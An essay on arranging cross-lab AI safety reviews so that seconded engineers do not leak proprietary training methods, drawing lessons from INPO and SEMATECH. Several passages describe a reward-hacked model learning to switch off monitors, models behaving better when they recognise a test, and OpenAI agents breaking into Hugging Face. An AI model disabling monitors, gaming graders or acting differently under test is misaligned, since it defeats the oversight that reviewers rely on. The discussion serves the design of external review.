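# Seconded staff and the protection of proprietary methods in cross-lab AI safety reviews

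## What a cross-lab review would inspect and what could leak

In a cross-lab safety review, engineers from one AI company would inspect how a competitor trains, tests and guards its models. They could then take the competitor's methods back to their own employer, because some of the most valuable methods are short enough to remember. The companies involved are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for the same customers and often for the same researchers.

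The idea comes from nuclear power. US utilities check on one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reviews its members' plants with teams that include engineers on loan from other members. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to examine what similar voluntary industry bodies could do about the risks of frontier AI.

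In a cross-lab AI safety review, a seconded reviewer is someone whose employer (the home lab) lends them to the team reviewing another lab (the host lab) and takes them back afterwards. Seconded reviewers differ from the embedded evaluators that leaders of frontier labs called for in September 2026. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who do not work for a competitor and who spend weeks or months inside a lab with access to its internal systems. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the labs committed to giving them much the same access to training, evaluation and deployment as an employee has. The labs still worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to a competitor, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Seconded reviewers would increase that worry because a competitor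 pays their salary.

### What a reviewer would have to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often had only a short time with the final checkpoint, the version of the model that the lab was about to release. Such testing puts few proprietary methods at risk, since anyone can query a released model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons why it falls short. A model can do serious harm inside the lab long before release. Much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, such as whether the lab's monitors cover every place where it runs. And a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded work itself. But its argument is supported by the Hugging Face incident of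 July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development than the stage a final-checkpoint test would have covered.

A useful review therefore needs access inside the lab. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should have access to model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff, in proportion to what the audit is meant to establish. For a cross-lab review, the material falls into three categories: the training pipeline, the evaluations and the lab's security.

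The training pipeline is the data, code, reward signals and procedures by which a lab produces a model. A reviewer might ask whether training ever rewarded the model for working against its developers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists the absence of any such reward as the first of four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. Such a reward can arise unintentionally. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose a model finishes a programming task by switching off a monitor that was in its way, and the grader checks only whether the program runs. The attempt gets full marks, and the model becomes a little more likely to switch off monitors.

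To find such a fault, a reviewer needs the training tasks, the grader's code or instructions, a good sample of the attempts that scored well, and checkpoints from several stages of training. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, summarised in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), showed that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning goes on. A single late checkpoint would not show this trend. But the tasks and graders are also a large part of what makes the model good. An engineer who reads a grader to see whether it lets cheating pass also learns how the host teaches a model to write software.

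Labs run evaluations to find out what a model can do and is inclined to do. A reviewer might take a published claim, such as that the model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon, and ask whether the lab tried hard enough to disprove it. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell exactly what conditions a lab tested under, whether the result holds beyond those conditions, or whether the lab softened or withheld bad findings. To find out, the reviewer would need a full list of published and unpublished test runs, the transcripts, and the details of each run: which checkpoint the lab tested, what tools the model had, and how many attempts it got. Staff who ran the tests can explain why the lab left some runs out of its published account.

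This material reveals less about how to build a model than the training pipeline does, but it is still sensitive. A proper dangerous-capability test uses the lab's own techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. A competitor who saw an unreleased model's scores would also learn how far ahead the host is, and in which areas.

The last thing to inspect is security. A reviewer could ask whether one dishonest employee, or an intruder with that employee's password, could copy the model's weights out of the lab. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the model at scale, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the thief would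 escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that now restrain the developer. The same report finds that security varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

A security reviewer would ask for the list of people and programs that can reach the weights, the network design, the access logs, the record of past incidents and the results of any attacks the lab has paid specialists to attempt. Other industries undergo such inspections. RAND, the American research organisation, studied seven US security compliance regimes, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to find lessons for AI labs. The reviewer would leave with a list of the host's weak points, which would be very useful to a thief but of little use to a competitor's product team.

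That makes anyone who holds such a list a target. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two near-misses in 2026 at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive. A review body with files on several labs could expect more determined attackers.

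### What could leak, and how

The secrets in all this material differ in how easily a person can carry them.

Model weights are too large to memorise, so a reviewer would have to copy them to leak them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A large body of code would also have to be copied. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and suggests that the theft of weights could wipe out years of technological advantage.

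Data and reward designs fall somewhere in between. A training dataset is at least as bulky as the weights, but an attentive engineer could write down a fair part of the design behind it from memory that evening. The design includes which sources were used and in what proportions, what the filters removed, and what the graders rewarded and penalised. Labs also have no settled way to protect this information. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers the protection of data-filtering methods along with other defences, calls the whole field of securing algorithmic secrets "significantly underdeveloped".

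An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that makes training cheaper or models better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that among the industry's secrets "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He gave no example and was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage at the time, so the figure is best treated as an estimate from an insider with a stake in the issue. The arithmetic below shows that the figure is plausible.

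The knowledge that an approach works, or that it fails, is even shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Amodei says in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done. OpenAI's model showed users only its final answers and kept the reasoning hidden, but every competitor could learn from the release that the approach worked. It is hard to know from outside how much that helped DeepSeek. Amodei attributes the quick succession to the new kind of training still being cheap, so that any company with a strong base model could manage it. Knowledge of failure may be as valuable, because an engineer who hears that a rival spent three months on an idea and dropped it can save their own lab the three months.

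A host can search bags, take away phones, disable the ports on the reviewer's computer and watch the network for large transfers. These controls work well for weights and code, which can leave the building only on a device or over the network. They also protect datasets, and they make a reward design harder to take out in full, because the reviewer leaves without notes. A device search is useless against an algorithmic insight or the news that an approach failed, because the reviewer can remember either one.

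Even an honest reviewer can leak information. Suppose that, a month after the review, the reviewer's home lab meets to decide which of two experiments to fund, and the reviewer knows that the host tried one of them and gave it up. Saying so would breach confidence, but the reviewer can hardly argue for that experiment either, and colleagues may well notice the silence.

### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that a host lab has found a method that cuts the compute (the amount of calculation) needed for a training run by 20%, and that a competitor is about to spend $1 billion on such a run. If the competitor learns the method, it can train the same model for $800 million and save $200 million. Or it can still spend $1 billion and get a model that would otherwise have cost $1.25 billion, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. The second is more likely if Amodei is right that companies reinvest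 efficiency savings in smarter models.

Gains of this size are common. Amodei calls such a gain a "compute multiplier" and reports that every frontier company regularly finds ones of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and rarely about 10 times. In early 2025 he also guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that pace, a multiplier of 1.25 equals about two months of ordinary progress (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.16 of a year).

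The $200 million is a rough estimate. It could be too high, because the method might not suit the competitor's models, or the competitor might have found it by the spring without the leak, which would then have been worth only the head start. It could also be too low, because the method would keep saving money on each later run until something better replaced it.

The reviewer might have to remember only one sentence, such as "train only every other layer for the first half of the run, then all of them". (Layers are the stages through which a neural network passes its input. The method is invented, like the numbers, and there is no reason to expect it to work.) That sentence has sixteen words and fewer than eighty characters, while the weights take up two trillion bytes. If the competitor's engineers had already thought of the method but had not dared to risk a billion dollars on it, the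 five words "it holds up at scale" would be enough to tell them what they needed to know.

### What the law calls a trade secret

Under US federal law, a sentence of sixteen words could be a trade secret. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers all kinds of scientific, technical and business information, including methods and processes, whether or not anyone has written it down. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, divides the test into three elements. The people who could profit from the information must not know it or be able to find it out readily by fair means; its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret; and it must have economic value because it is secret.

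Facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, so a reviewer who leaves without any documents may still take the host's property. A new combination of published techniques can also qualify, even if each technique is common knowledge, and AI training recipes often mix published and unpublished methods. Because the law requires reasonable steps to protect a secret, a host would be rash to admit a competitor's staff without strict confidentiality terms, which might weaken its own claim. But the skills that a person develops on the job are not trade secrets, so a reviewer who comes home a better judge of training runs has taken nothing that the law protects. Labs and their former researchers can end up in court over the difference between that kind of judgement and a remembered method.

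### Four designs for a review

There are four main ways to arrange a review so that the host's secrets stay with the host.

Under the INPO model of secondment, labs lend engineers to a review team, and the engineers return to their home labs after the review. Confidentiality agreements would bind them, and a cooling-off period could keep them from doing competing work for a time afterwards.

Neutral staff are reviewers employed directly by a body that does not compete with the labs. Brundage and colleagues favour independent auditors of this kind, with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction.

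A clean room is a controlled room or computer where reviewers can examine the material itself but cannot freely copy or remove it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a variant in which only part of the team sees the most sensitive items, on the host's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

Reviewers who work from summary evidence see only the host's results, statistics or written claims, or an AI system's report on material too sensitive to share. A review can also combine designs. For example, neutral staff might inspect the graders in a clean room but receive only summaries of everything else.

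## Engineers on loan from other utilities at INPO

The American nuclear industry founded INPO in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough. It recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the country has belonged to INPO since its founding. The members' chief executives sit on its board, and their dues pay for most of its budget. INPO has no legal authority over its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds that authority and inspects plants for compliance with federal rules, while INPO compares them with more demanding standards that it writes with its members.

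### Loaned employees and visiting peers

Members lend people to INPO in two ways. A loaned employee moves to INPO for 18 to 24 months, works alongside the permanent staff and then returns to the utility. A peer evaluator joins a single visit to another company's plant and returns within weeks. The figures below come from INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and from the chapter INPO wrote in January 2025 for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the NRC published in May 2026.

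| | 2007 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | about 300 | about 305 |
| Permanent and loaned staff together | about 360 | about 375 |
| Peers lent for short assignments | more than 600 (in 2006) | about 650 (estimate for the year) |
| Team for a full plant evaluation | 15 to 20 | 18 to 25 |
| Member companies | 27 | 22 |

About 60 people were therefore on loan in 2007 and about 70 in 2025. That is less than a fifth of everyone at INPO, but loaned employees and liaison engineers from abroad make up about a third of the technical staff. A few of INPO's permanent employees also spend some time at a member company.

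Loaned employees bring recent experience of running a plant and return home with long training in how to judge one. Peers know a particular job because they are still doing it. When a plant asks for help with a maintenance task, for example, INPO looks for a peer from another plant that handles the task especially well. The peers also see how someone else does their job. INPO lists this among the benefits of the programme because they can share what they learn with their own stations, but an AI lab being reviewed by another lab would consider such sharing a leak.

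### The evaluation of Point Beach

In September 1990 Timothy Polich, an NRC engineer, accompanied an INPO team to the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin. *Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant* (Polich, 1991) describes each stage of the evaluation for his superiors. INPO has since changed parts of the procedure, but the account shows how much a visiting engineer gets to see.

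According to Persensky (1985) in *INPO Accreditation Training*, INPO prepares to review a training programme by scheduling the visit, selecting a team manager and then recruiting peer evaluators. The Point Beach team had 22 members, including experienced INPO evaluators, trainees and peers from the industry, and 18 of the 22 stayed for both weeks. By 2007 a full team also included senior reactor operators, an executive adviser from the industry and peers from the host's own company.

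The team manager began preparations with a one-day visit to the plant, where he or she toured the site, met its managers and asked for any further documents the team needed. Another INPO department compiled a report on the plant's operating record, its last evaluation and what the utility had done about the findings. The evaluators studied this report along with equipment-failure data, plant procedures and records of completed repairs. They then wrote a plan for each of eight areas, such as operations, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. The manager of the previous team and the executive who had led the previous exit meeting came to give the new team their candid opinions of the plant.

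The evaluators divided the whole plant among themselves and walked through it, including the areas with high radiation. They wrote each defect on a blue index card and passed it to the colleague who covered that subject. The maintenance evaluators then picked 25 to 75 cards and gave the plant copies. Plant staff had a few days to say whether they already knew of each defect and when they expected to fix it. The exercise tested the plant's system for finding faults as well as the condition of its equipment.

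Evaluators spent much of the remaining time watching people work. They followed jobs from start to finish where they could, and interviewed mechanics, operators, engineers, supervisors and managers. INPO's evaluations also include watching control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Every evening the team compared notes, and the next day its senior members discussed the results with their counterparts at the plant. They always presented criticism as the team's view, so a peer from another utility did not have to criticize the host alone.

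The evaluators did not interrupt the work they were watching. When they saw workers break a procedure or an industrial-safety rule, they sometimes waited a day or two before telling the plant, unless someone was in imminent danger, so that they could find out whether the lapse was typical. Polich pointed out that NRC inspectors would have spoken up during the observation. His other reservations were that the written observations, though accurate, did not always convey how serious a problem was, and that he saw no method for making sure the team covered all of INPO's standards.

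Before leaving, the team gave the utility a draft of all its written observations. Qualified colleagues and a department manager at INPO's headquarters in Atlanta then reviewed the proposed findings, and could drop some and add others. Senior managers had to approve the final report. Leaving the judgement to INPO limits how far a visiting peer with a grudge or a commercial motive could influence the result, but it does not limit what the peer learns.

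About two weeks after the visit, a senior INPO executive and the team manager returned to Point Beach for the exit meeting, where the utility's senior managers could comment on the findings and correct mistakes. The utility then had to answer each finding in writing, and the final report included its answers. The utility also had to report its progress six months later, and again six weeks before the next evaluation.

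INPO also grades the plant. It began to assess overall performance in 1983 and later turned the assessment into a number from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the margin of nuclear safety is substantially reduced). INPO tells the utility's chief executive the number privately at the exit meeting. In 2007, INPO reported that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

Plants still receive a visit about every two years, but since 2021 large and small teams have alternated. The full evaluation is now a peer review under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, and the review teams can include engineers from abroad. Midway between these reviews, INPO sends a smaller team, usually three INPO people and one peer from the industry, and enlarges it if the plant's record raises concerns. INPO monitors performance data continuously between visits.

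### Who may read the report

The utility and INPO both promise to keep the evaluation report confidential. Other members receive general lessons but not the details of a particular plant's evaluation. However, the utilities' jointly sponsored insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees the reports, and the results affect what members pay for insurance. This gives chief executives a financial reason to care about a low grade.

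The NRC may read the reports but avoids keeping them. An October 1988 agreement, reproduced in the file on an inquiry by Senator Alfonse D'Amato (1990), allows NRC staff to read evaluations at the plants or at INPO's offices in Atlanta, and to observe an evaluation if the host consents. In August 1990 the agency told its resident inspectors, who work at the plants, to read every report and check that it broadly agreed with the NRC's own findings and that the utility had reported any significant safety problem. According to GAO, the inspectors were not to take possession of reports, circulate copies inside the agency or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action.

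NRC staff told GAO that the agency would have to release any report in its possession if the Freedom of Information Act required it, whatever it had agreed with INPO. That helps explain these rules, because a report that stays in the utility's office is not in the NRC's possession. However, if INPO learns that a utility has failed to comply with federal rules and has not reported it, INPO commits to making sure the NRC is told.

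The NRC did hold copies of another kind of INPO document: analyses of incidents at nuclear plants, which INPO sent to its members as warnings and gave to the agency voluntarily. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, sued for the analyses in 1984, and INPO joined the case on the NRC's side. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, the district judge, Jackson (1990), ruled for the agency, reasoning that it would work less well if it could not keep its promise of confidentiality to INPO.

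On 21 August 1992 the full federal appeals court in Washington also ruled that the reports could stay secret, and it gave a broader reason. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information. As the Justice Department explains, under a 1974 test information counted as confidential if disclosing it would impair the government's ability to obtain such information or would cause competitive harm. The court kept that test but added a simpler rule for information that companies provide voluntarily. According to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s digest of the ruling, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the exemption covers any such commercial or financial information that the provider would not customarily release to the public.

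It was therefore enough that INPO had volunteered its reports and normally kept them private. INPO did not need to show that a competitor could profit from them. The ruling did not directly address plant evaluations, although its reasoning would seem to cover an evaluation that INPO gave the NRC voluntarily. It also did not address what one member learns about another, because the Act governs only what the government must release.

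### Whether the public should see the reports

Critics object that INPO does part of a public regulator's work in private. Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition campaigning against a reactor in New York State, made this case in a letter that D'Amato passed to the NRC in 1990. The coalition argued that an INPO evaluation replaces work by the NRC, so the public should be able to read it as it reads the NRC's own reports. It cited INPO's reports on Seabrook, a plant in New Hampshire. Citizens' groups had obtained these reports and, by the coalition's account, found problems in crucial safety systems that the NRC's licensing process had not dealt with.

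The Seabrook reports changed the NRC's practice. A House subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed the plant without reviewing some of them. The NRC first answered that it did not need to read every INPO document, because utilities had to report serious defects anyway. A few months later, it instructed inspectors to read every evaluation.

GAO then examined whether INPO was replacing the regulator. It found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work. And about a dozen times in two years, NRC staff had dropped a planned public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued about 90 such notices a year, so it dropped around one in sixteen. GAO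 recommended that it publish them regardless of INPO's warnings.

Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues in all eight areas that INPO evaluated. Some gap is to be expected, since INPO holds plants to a higher standard than the law does, and Public Citizen was a committed opponent of the industry. Still, outsiders could not have made the comparison if the reports had stayed secret.

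In March 2026 the NRC adopted changes that, together with others already in place or proposed, cut its baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Two weeks earlier Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's trade association, argued at an NRC conference that plants would still be watched if the regulator paid them less attention. She listed INPO's teams among the remaining layers of scrutiny, according to the transcript, NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). If INPO's visits help to justify fewer public inspections, the public has a stronger claim to know what INPO's teams find.

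INPO replies that publication would ruin the reports. Its officials told GAO that staff would speak less openly and that a utility worried about its finances and reputation would become defensive. The utility would then concentrate on meeting the legal requirements, whereas INPO exists to get utilities to exceed them. The reports also focus on where a plant falls short of a standard of excellence, so even a safe plant could look bad in the newspapers.

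This is a plausible account of how people behave, since an evaluation depends on mechanics and operators talking freely to strangers, and Polich saw plant staff become defensive even in private meetings. But INPO is an interested party. Its chief executive, Robert Willard, told the March conference that INPO had not been very open with the NRC 13 years earlier and was now much more so. American plants reached record levels of performance over the same period. This is some evidence that reviews can stay frank when a well-informed outsider reads them and keeps them confidential, but we can infer little from it about whether they would stay frank if published.

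The benefits of private candour are real but hard to measure. Michael King, a senior NRC official, said at the same conference that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant's performance slipping before the NRC did, while the plant still met every legal requirement. The typical American reactor ran at 63% of capacity in the early 1980s and the median now exceeds 93%, but better equipment and NRC supervision must have contributed to the increase. INPO's regular evaluations also failed to prevent the corrosion discovered in 2002 in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which INPO blamed on shortfalls in the plant's safety culture.

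### Why utilities lend their engineers

A utility that admits visitors from another company gives them free access to its plant for two weeks. It has had little to lose, chiefly because the visitors' employers could not take its customers. For most of the last century, as Hempling explains in *From Monopoly to Competition*, American utilities were monopolies, each with an exclusive government franchise for its territory. An engineer from Georgia who saw a better way to schedule repairs at Point Beach could use it at home without taking customers from the Wisconsin utility.

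The utilities also run similar reactors. American plants use two main types, built by a handful of suppliers, so a fault at one plant is often a warning to others. In early 1990, for example, both INPO and the NRC were preparing alerts about a type of relief valve that had given trouble at three plants. A member that shares its failures can expect useful warnings in return. AI labs likewise train broadly similar models by broadly similar methods, so a lab that discovered a dangerous flaw in its training could spare the others the same mistake. But this similarity also makes it easy for a competitor to adopt a good training method.

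Utilities also share the consequences of an accident, which is the central theme of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO. After Three Mile Island, each utility knew that a bad accident at any other company's plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. INPO gives the same reason for its members' support. Part of the shared risk is financial, because members insure their plants jointly and a badly run plant is a risk to the pool that covers the rest. Members can therefore gain from correcting a weak performer. The incentives in AI are mixed. A disaster at one lab could bring regulation on all of them, but a smaller failure might send that lab's customers to its competitors.

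Electricity deregulation provides a partial test of these explanations, because it removed some territorial monopolies but left the shared risk in place. By 2007 some utilities were competing with one another, but INPO reported that they still understood the need to share operating information. Its chapter in the NRC report repeats the point for 2025. Both statements come from INPO, which depends on its members' goodwill and would be unlikely to publicise any distrust among them.

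Competition evidently did not stop companies from lending people, though the staffing figures are a rough check. Between 2007 and 2025, the number of people on loan rose from about 60 to about 70, and the number of short-term peers also rose slightly, although INPO had five fewer members by the end. The figures do not show whether hosts became more guarded with their visitors, and they do not cover the years before competition, which began before 2007.

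INPO's list of information too private to share includes power-market data, and in 2007 it also included some cost data. INPO expects members to use what they learn to improve their plants, not to gain a competitive advantage. These aims overlap, because a plant that shuts down less often is both safer and more profitable. Competing utilities probably tolerate the overlap because electricity is the same whoever generates it, and a few more hours of output at one plant take little business from another. A frontier lab, however, could use a rival's training method to win the rival's customers.

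INPO's secrecy thus mainly protects frank criticism, while methods are meant to spread. INPO sends its members descriptions of practices that have worked at other plants, and its peers take others back to their own utilities. Evaluators do not need the market data that INPO keeps private, because it has no bearing on whether a pump will start in an emergency. An AI reviewer who has to read the host's graders could not avoid the host's commercial secrets in the same way. Keeping ratings private and giving criticism in the team's name might well help a lab's staff speak openly to visitors from a rival, but it would not stop those visitors from remembering the lab's methods. A long loan would not serve as a cooling-off period either, because a loaned employee keeps seeing new material until the last week and then returns to the home lab.

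## Engineers on loan among rival chip makers at SEMATECH

Chip makers compete for the same buyers, and much of their advantage comes from secret manufacturing methods, so they resemble frontier labs more closely than utilities do. In the late 1980s, fourteen American companies nevertheless lent engineers to a joint organisation called SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology.

SEMATECH was a research body set up to develop better ways of making chips. Unlike a safety reviewer, it was not asked to inspect its members or judge their work. Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, Motorola, AT&T and nine others founded it in August 1987, after Japanese companies had taken a large part of their market. The members accounted for about 80% of American chip-making capacity. They paid at least half of an annual budget of about $200 million, and the Defense Department contributed $100 million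 a year. SEMATECH built a factory in Austin, Texas, but its by-laws prohibited it from selling chips.

### The assignees and their agreements

SEMATECH called its seconded engineers assignees. At the end of September 1989 it had 197 of them, usually on two-year terms, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). In the operating divisions, 181 assignees held engineering or management posts, filling 51% of the positions there. Each company sent between 3 and 27 people, roughly in line with its dues. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) reports 212 assignees among 336 technical and management staff, or 63%, by March 1991. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) gives about 220 out of 400 technical staff, with stays of 6 to 30 months. By each count, assignees made up more than half of the technical workforce,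 compared with about a third at INPO.

SEMATECH looked for assignees with five to ten years of relevant experience who ranked in the top 10 to 15% of their field. One company screened seven applicants for every one it sent to an interview. SEMATECH promised not to hire an assignee permanently without the home company's consent, to reassure employers who might otherwise hold back their best engineers.

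Despite that promise, some engineers did not return to their home companies. Of the 41 assignees who had left by the end of June 1989, 12 had finished their terms and returned, while 8 had retired or resigned from their companies. Most of the others were on short assignments or had never intended to move to Texas. A frontier lab would worry about resignations too, since a secondment introduces its engineers to its competitors.

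Every member signed a participation agreement with rules on proprietary information and intellectual property. *Sematech's burgeoning patents may be future revenue generator* (Dunn, 1997) reports the general counsel's explanation of how the rules treated patents. If an assignee invented something, the patent belonged to the home company, but every other member could use the invention without paying royalties. The home company could also license it to outsiders, as long as the license didn't shut out other members. Companies could accept these terms fairly easily for inventions made in Austin, but they were more reluctant to share methods they already had.

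### What the members kept back

Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, such as coating, baking and etching a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A company's process is the exact sequence and settings of those steps. It strongly affects the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work.

SEMATECH planned to run complete processes in its own factory and borrowed them from members to save time. AT&T supplied the process for a 64-kilobit memory chip, along with partly processed wafers and temporary staff from two of its plants. In March 1989 SEMATECH completed the first of these chips made entirely in Austin. But AT&T considered the technology proprietary, so SEMATECH could not give the process-flow data to its other members. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told GAO that improving the yield further would therefore not benefit the other members.

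For the next generation of chips, SEMATECH instead paid Hewlett-Packard to design test devices and planned to give every member the resulting technology, including the process-flow data. A process developed for a test device was evidently easier to share than one a member was making money from.

The whole programme soon moved away from manufacturing processes. SEMATECH had planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, largely on building and running the factory, but in 1989 it turned to the companies that supply chip makers with machines and materials. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went on outside research, mainly contracts with these suppliers, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), and the factory was running at about 60% of capacity. Irwin and Klenow give a higher figure for projects with equipment makers in 1991, about $130 million out of $233 million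 (56%), up from less than $30 million two years earlier.

All the members needed chip-making equipment, so they could work on it together without describing how they used it. SEMATECH developed common methods for evaluating machines, improving them and demonstrating what they could do before factories depended on them. It also began work on standards for computer-controlled factories. In an offshoot founded in 1995 to prepare for larger wafers, members agreed with their Japanese counterparts to accept only two carrier systems for the new size. The previous size had ten, which made it hard to combine machines from different suppliers. Assignees filled about 90% of the offshoot's technical posts, so competitors were still willing to lend people for this kind of work.

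Accounts of why SEMATECH changed direction differ. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) found that SEMATECH's original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology had proved hard to achieve, and that the more modest programme produced significant tangible results. GAO cites an internal study that found members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, a level that threatened the suppliers' survival. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) says the main reason was that members did not want to share process technologies critical to their success in the market.

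These explanations are compatible, and AT&T's refusal supports the last one. But some members seem to have wanted more joint work on processes. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing processes for advanced chips to funding equipment companies.

The new programme also gave suppliers reason to worry about leaks, because they competed with one another and now had to bring their machines to a common site. In response, SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own premises and generally let them own the resulting intellectual property. Ham and colleagues describe a similar change at Selete, a Japanese consortium that first tested every machine in one central laboratory. Selete later put up temporary barriers between similar machines and tested some at the suppliers' plants.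 An AI review body would also risk leaks between competitors if it gathered material from several labs in one office.

### What the assignees spread

The assignees did take useful knowledge home, as SEMATECH intended. In the winter of 1990–91 GAO interviewed executives from seven member companies. Five of them said that personal contact through the assignees was the most effective way to transfer technology. All seven rated the assignee programme very effective and said that SEMATECH's research had improved their operations. Four companies had adopted its methods for evaluating and improving equipment, and two had used its factory designs in building their own. These executives sat on SEMATECH's technical advisory board, so they had some stake in its success. But of 19 returning engineers whom GAO interviewed later, 14 also called their time there valuable or very valuable.

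Members also learned from talking to one another. They often found that they were protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems, and by comparing notes they could see which solutions had worked and which had failed. Frontier labs may have many secrets in common too, but a lab can rarely be sure without revealing its own. A lab loses little by revealing a method that a competitor already knows, but it cannot take the disclosure back if the competitor turns out not to know it.

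To look for the effects of this sharing, Irwin and Klenow used company accounts to compare research spending, as a share of sales, at 71 American chip companies, six of them SEMATECH members, between 1970 and 1993. After allowing for lasting differences between companies and for industry-wide changes, they estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year. That suggests the members were avoiding duplicate work, since spending would have risen if SEMATECH had mainly got them to do extra research. The estimate has weaknesses, because companies chose whether to join and the data cover fewer than half of the members. It also measures the effect of everything SEMATECH did, so we cannot tell how much of the saving came from the assignees.

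Intel paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production. A lab that lent engineers to a safety review could not expect a comparable return, so it would have less reason to accept the risk of a leak.

The success of the assignee programme is a mixed sign for a lab deciding whether to admit a competitor's engineers. It shows that people who work beside their rivals for two years bring home methods their employers can use. SEMATECH's members had agreed to share the methods that assignees brought home, and GAO's reviews mention no case of an assignee taking another company's private process. But the lack of such cases is weak evidence that assignees could keep a secret, because members were reluctant to bring private processes to Austin at all.

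### The shared layer in AI safety

The companies in SEMATECH collaborated on work that all of them needed and that none relied on to win customers from the others. Each kept its own manufacturing process to itself. AI labs could collaborate on some kinds of safety work in the same way.

Test methods are the most promising area for joint work, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried some of their own on each other's models. Engineers from several labs could work out how to detect a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and agree on what a lab must report about each test run. Each lab could then apply the methods to its own models, much as chip makers used SEMATECH's methods to evaluate machines for their own factories. Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model are harder to share because they also help a lab improve its products.

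Labs could share many incident reports too. A lab that found a grader rewarding its model for switching off a monitor could warn the others without showing them the task or the grader's code. This is harder when the cause is an unusual training method, because a report that left the method out might be too vague to help anyone.

Much security practice also belongs in the work that labs share. They could compare ways to limit access to model weights or detect large transfers, and could test each security product once on behalf of all labs. Each lab would have to keep any list of its own weak points private.

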